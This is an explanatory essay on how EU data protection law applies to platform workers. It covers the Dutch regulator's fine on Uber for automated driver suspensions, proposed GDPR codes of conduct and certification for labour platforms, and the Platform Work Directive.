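In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a far larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of drivers in France. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful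 automated decision-making* gives the number of complainants as 171 and the period of the incidents as 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber had violated Article 22 and also Article 13, which requires companies to inform people about automated decisions when collecting their data.

Fraud alerts and low ratings had different consequences, and Uber disputes only some of the facts. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the types of deactivation the decision covers, and Sterling reports Uber's response in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

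| Reason | Temporary deactivation | Permanent deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud, such as unnecessary detours | The authority found that it was fully automated; Uber says it was usually brief | Not among the violations CNIL lists; Uber says a person always reviewed these cases |
| Low customer ratings | The authority found that it was fully automated | The authority found that it was fully automated; Uber says it never automated permanent closures |

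Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, saying that in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That is a fair point about scale, but the figure covers a single year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to PPC Land, and the legal maximum is 4%.

In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said the authority had looked at "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court had made a final decision as of October 2026.

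The length of the suspensions could be important in the appeal. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court thought a temporary block was too short to matter much, whereas the authority considered such blocks significant because drivers could not earn money through Uber while they lasted. The authority's view seems more realistic, since a driver who has to pay rent and a car lease may not be able to manage a week without income, even if Uber later restores the account. But a block of an hour or two would be a much weaker case.

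### What a fine does for the worker

A fine goes to the state and does not reopen drivers' accounts or replace their lost earnings. Nor does it establish that the drivers were innocent or that their ratings were unfair, because the authority objected that nobody had checked. If Uber now reviewed an old case properly, it might still keep the account closed.

People who still work on the platform benefit most. A company that risks losing hundreds of millions of euros has a good reason to pay for human reviewers, and Uber did change its policies at some point before the fine. It is hard to know how much the investigation contributed to that change, since drivers were also suing the company during the same years.

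Drivers who lost their accounts have to claim compensation separately, under Article 82 of the GDPR. The authority's findings should help them, particularly on whether a human was involved, which is hard for workers to prove themselves. PersonalData.io, the Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Sterling that it is preparing a class action for compensation. Drivers would still have to show what they lost, and Uber will probably argue that many suspensions were short or justified. Any payment to a driver whose account was closed in 2018 will come at least eight years after the closure.

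## Writing a data protection code for labour platforms

Drivers who sued Uber or complained to a regulator waited years to learn how the GDPR applied to them. Silberman and Johnston hoped that platforms could settle some of these questions in advance through a code of conduct under Article 40, and their paper includes draft text for one. In the subtitle, they ask whether such a code can help "workers and socially responsible platforms", so they evidently expected at least some platforms to want one.

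### How a code comes about

Under Article 40 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a code must come from an association or other body that represents controllers or processors (companies that handle data on a controller's behalf). A trade union represents workers, so it cannot submit a code alone, but it can help an industry association write one. In Italy, trade and consumer associations jointly drafted a telemarketing code, which the regulator approved in March 2023, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Italian Data Protection Authority approves Code of Conduct on Telemarketing* (2023).

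The association sends its draft to the national data protection authority, which approves the code if it complies with the GDPR and contains sufficient safeguards. If the code covers several countries, the European Data Protection Board must first give an opinion, and the European Commission can then give the code general validity throughout the EU. Uber and Upwork operate across Europe, so a code meant for them would probably need the Board's opinion.

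Every code for private companies also needs a monitoring body, which the authority accredits. This body must be independent, free of conflicts of interest, and have a procedure for complaints. It can suspend or exclude a company that breaks the code, but the authority keeps all its powers.

A company that signs the code can use its membership as evidence that it complies with the GDPR, and an authority must consider that membership when deciding on a fine. The GDPR sets no fixed discount, but a 5% reduction would have saved Uber about €41 million on the fine of almost €825 million that the Dutch authority announced in August 2026. A small freelance platform that does not expect a fine has much less to gain.

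### What the platform code would cover

Three of the topics Silberman and Johnston list for the code on their slides are disputed points of law: what counts as personal data on a labour platform, how far other people's rights limit access under Article 15(4), and when Article 22 applies. A code could give practical answers to these. For example, it could let drivers see each rating with the week of the trip but not the time, so they can spot a pattern without identifying the passenger.

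Another topic for the code is the information that platforms must give workers, which Silberman and Johnston sum up as "no secret ratings". A duty to inform would help people like Jörg Sprave, the YouTube creator, who had to guess that the company was labelling his videos before he could ask for the labels. The platform would have to tell workers about such labels without waiting for an access request.

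They also want guidance on making rating systems transparent, accurate and fair. Such guidance could achieve more than the right to rectification, which deals with one error at a time. If customers keep giving couriers one star because restaurants are slow, correcting a single rating does little for the next courier. A code could require the app to ask customers about the food and the delivery separately.

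Sometimes the client is a controller too. A company that hires through a platform might keep its own spreadsheet of freelancers to avoid. A rejected freelancer would have to ask that company for the data, perhaps knowing only its username. The code would explain who has to answer requests in such cases and set out best practices for making data easier to obtain.

Finally, the code would provide for mediation or another form of outside dispute resolution. Workers could still go to the regulator or to court, as Article 40 requires. The article refers to disputes "with regard to processing", which may be a significant limit. In the German dispute over €8 and a faulty GPS record, a mediator under the code could have told the platform to correct the location. The mediator would probably have needed wider powers to make the platform pay the fee as well, and platforms would have had to grant those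 powers voluntarily.

### Lessons from earlier voluntary codes

Nogarede, Silberman and Bronowicka note in *Improving Workplace Data Protection* (2024) that the 2020 paper compares Article 40 with codes that employers in global supply chains developed for themselves, and considers their shortcomings. A company that writes its own code can choose undemanding rules and a friendly inspector. Article 40 makes both harder, because a regulator has to approve the text and accredit the monitoring body. Nogarede and colleagues call this "regulated self-regulation".

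Vague wording is a risk even when the drafters support workers. Johnston and colleagues describe the Good Work Code of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, an American advocacy group. The code calls for a liveable wage, safety and stability, but companies that sign need only commit to "exploring ways" to make work more stable and reliable. A regulator would probably reject such loose wording if it replaced a duty under the GDPR, but might accept it for promises that go beyond the law.

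The best precedent for platforms is Germany's Crowdsourcing Code of Conduct, under which the GPS dispute was settled. Eight platforms joined the code. Its ten principles include fair payment, a regulated process for approving work, and data protection, according to WageIndicator's *How a code of conduct can empower workers in the gig economy*. Its Ombuds Office has two worker representatives, two platform representatives and a neutral chair. Johnston and colleagues report that the office resolved more than 40 cases between 2017 and 2020, mostly by consensus. Many cases concerned refused payments or closed accounts, and in several the office found a misunderstanding or technical error.

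This record supports the case for outside mediation. Some disputes need only a neutral person willing to look at the data. But 40 cases is very few for platforms that, according to WageIndicator, serve more than two million workers. Many of those workers may rarely take a job, and some complaints were no doubt settled earlier. Even so, most workers with a grievance probably never reached the office.

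Johnston and colleagues largely accept the obvious objection to any voluntary code, which is that the worst platforms will not sign it. They point out that platforms can leave voluntary schemes at any time, and that those that stay may bear costs their competitors avoid. In Bologna, several platforms signed a local charter of workers' rights in May 2018, after couriers went on strike. When the Italian government invited platforms to national talks later that year, they showed little interest, and legislators passed new rules instead.

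Silberman and Johnston hope a code would also clarify the law, which applies to every platform. For some of their topics, this could help workers even on platforms that don't sign. If an authority approves a code that treats ratings as personal data, workers on any platform can cite that view in a complaint, although a court need not follow it. But only platforms that sign would have to accept the mediator or redesign their rating systems. The EDPB could also clarify the definition of personal data in guidelines without any platform's consent, which Silberman and Johnston list as another strategy. The strongest reason for a code is therefore the practical help it would give workers on the platforms that sign.

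### What became of the draft

No data protection authority appears to have approved a code for labour platforms. CNIL's April 2026 map, *GDPR codes of conduct*, shows codes for sectors such as insurance, credit and clinical research, and three that concern employment, but none for platforms. The EDPB's public register had 41 entries in early December 2026, according to its Italian version, *Codici di condotta*, though some are only rules for accrediting monitoring bodies. A sector does not have to be large to get a code, since the EDPB's *Codes of conduct* lists one for Danish parochial church councils.

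The idea later attracted some support. Chambers' *An Ethical Gig Economy in Europe Needs a Code of Conduct* reports that, after the Commission had proposed a directive on platform work, a round table favoured starting work on a GDPR code for gig platforms, with a strong ethical component.

The rule on who may submit a code probably explains much of the lack of progress. Unions want a code but need an association of platforms to submit it. Platforms could submit one, but they would have to state in writing that their ratings are personal data and then deal with the resulting access requests, and a possible reduction in a future fine gives them little incentive to do this.

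### Italy's code for employment agencies

The closest approved code is Assolavoro's *Codice di condotta per il settore delle APL* (2024). Assolavoro is the association of Italy's employment agencies, and its members account for about 85% of the turnover from temporary agency work. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, accepted Assolavoro as the code's sponsor because it found that the association adequately represents the sector's controllers and processors.

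The process was slow. Assolavoro opened a 30-day public consultation in November 2020, and the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali approved the code on 11 January 2024 (*Approvazione del codice di condotta per il settore delle Agenzie*, 2024).

Several of its rules answer questions that Silberman and Johnston raised for platforms:

- When an agency sends a worker to a client, both are normally controllers in their own right. The agency usually becomes a processor only if the client has outsourced a service to it.
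- Agencies may collect references from former employers only with the candidate's explicit permission.
- An agency that uses fully automated decisions must explain how they work and tell people about its regular checks for errors and discrimination.
- Agencies must have procedures for answering access and rectification requests electronically, promptly and in full.

The comparison is partly fair, because agencies and platforms both stand between a worker and a client, and both hold data that affect who gets work. But an Italian agency needs a licence and employs the temporary workers it sends out, while most platforms deny that they are employers. None of the Italian code's 18 articles is devoted to customer ratings, the main subject of the platform draft. Platforms also have more to lose from a code, because it would restrict the automated decisions that make up much of their management.

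The Italian code also shows why workers should want a say in the drafting. An industry association wrote it and a regulator approved it, although its wording on fully automated processing is looser than the GDPR's. The code allows such processing when necessary for the agencies' own activities, or with the person's consent. The necessity test in Article 22 of the GDPR is narrower, because the decision must be necessary for a contract with that person. The code cites Article 22, so a court would probably apply the stricter test.

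### Certification as an alternative

Silberman returned to the idea in 2024, in the paper he wrote with Justin Nogarede and Joanna Bronowicka for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The paper grew out of an October 2023 workshop in Brussels with officials, trade unionists, academics and technical experts. Nogarede and colleagues report that compliance with data protection law at work appears poor, and that participants saw no sign of improvement.

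Participants gave several reasons. Many companies keep incomplete records of the data they process, or have invested in software that cannot delete data properly. Fixing these problems costs money now, while the risk of a fine is uncertain and usually low. Authorities mostly act on complaints, which workers hesitate to make because employers see complaining as "taking hostile action against the firm". These are the impressions of one group of experts, and Silberman and Johnston call some of the evidence anecdotal, but the impressions fit the refusals and delays that drivers faced in the Amsterdam access cases.

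Four years after the original draft, the idea of a code had made little progress. Nogarede and colleagues still consider codes worth exploring, but suggest interviews and workshops on their content as a possible first step. They also extend the idea from platforms to employers in general and to companies that sell workplace software. A code for software companies could be efficient, because one change to a popular product would reach many employers. It would help platform workers less, since large platforms build their own systems.

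Certification under Articles 42 and 43 avoids the problem of who may write the rules, because any organisation, including a union, can draw up the criteria. A union could, for instance, write criteria requiring companies to let workers see and challenge every rating. A data protection authority or the EDPB must approve the criteria, and an accredited body or the authority then certifies companies for up to three years at a time. As with codes, authorities take certification into account when they set fines.

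As of May 2024, the EDPB's register contained only four approved certification schemes, none specific to a sector. Certification is also voluntary, so a union could write excellent criteria and have no platform apply. Outside pressure might help. Johnston and colleagues report that some platforms with poor scores on Faircrowdwork, a union website that reviews platforms, asked how to improve and then changed their contracts. They also suggest that unions persuade clients to include minimum standards for platform work in their purchasing policies. A company that buys thousands of translations a year could insist on a certified platform, but a person ordering a meal is unlikely to check for certification.

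### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, requires much of what the code would have asked platforms to do voluntarily. Its rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. It also requires EU countries to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform controls the worker, though the platform can try to disprove that the worker is an employee.

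| Topic in the 2020 draft | Rule in the Directive |
|---|---|
| Ratings as personal data | Workers can take their data elsewhere, including ratings and reviews |
| Article 22 | A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account |
| No secret ratings | Platforms must disclose what they monitor and evaluate, and the main factors in automated decisions |
| Fair and accurate evaluation | Platforms must assess the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years |
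| Easier access | Platforms must provide free tools for moving data |
| Outside mediation | Countries must ensure access to impartial dispute resolution |

The rule on portability fills a gap in the GDPR, which probably does not let workers take clients' reviews to another platform. It also treats ratings and reviews as workers' personal data, the point on which the 2020 paper depends. But no platform has to count ratings from a competitor, so a courier with an average of 4.9 may still have to start again without a rating.

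Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and talk to a contact person about it. This right is broader than Article 22, under which Uber could argue that a human had made the final choice. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

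The Directive would probably have helped the worker in the €8 dispute, because the platform relied on an automated location record. It would not help a freelancer whose client personally rejects a translation, unless an automated system supported that decision. It also does little to settle when clients are controllers, because its duties fall on platforms.

In his 2019 talk, Silberman set out what he wanted from such a directive, and the Directive includes a good part of it. It defines a labour platform, requires platforms to report data about their workforce, and makes them provide channels through which workers and their representatives can communicate. He also wanted platforms to give a reason for any nonpayment, suspension or termination, and the Directive requires this where automated systems are involved. His boldest wish was a right for workers to bargain collectively, "at least about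 design". The Directive encourages collective bargaining and gives employees' representatives a right to be consulted about automated systems, with help from an outside expert, but it does not give self-employed workers a right to negotiate how an app ranks them.

Joanna Bronowicka argued on Verfassungsblog (2023) that the proposed Directive did not go far beyond the GDPR and that its main achievement was to clarify existing rules and shift attention from data to working conditions. The code originally had much the same aim. The adopted Directive goes further in at least two respects, by requiring a human to decide on account closures and by extending portability to ratings.

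Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In a February 2026 guide for its members, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called the coming months "critical" and urged unions to press governments for laws centred on workers. The deadline matters because workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, a courier who loses an account must still rely mainly on the GDPR, which applies without a national law.

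### The Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One change would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Platforms could use this rule against drivers who want their trip records to calculate unpaid wages. At present drivers do not have to give a reason for a request. Under the new rule, they might have to go to court again to find out what counts as abuse.

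The package also contains the proposal to loosen Article 22. The Platform Work Directive would limit the proposal's effect on account closures, because it would still require a human to decide them. Workers would have less protection from automated decisions about pay or job allocation, although they could still ask for an explanation under the Directive.

The European Parliament and the Council must agree on these changes before they become law. This uncertainty gives platforms another reason to put off writing a code, since its rules on access and automated decisions might soon need redrafting.
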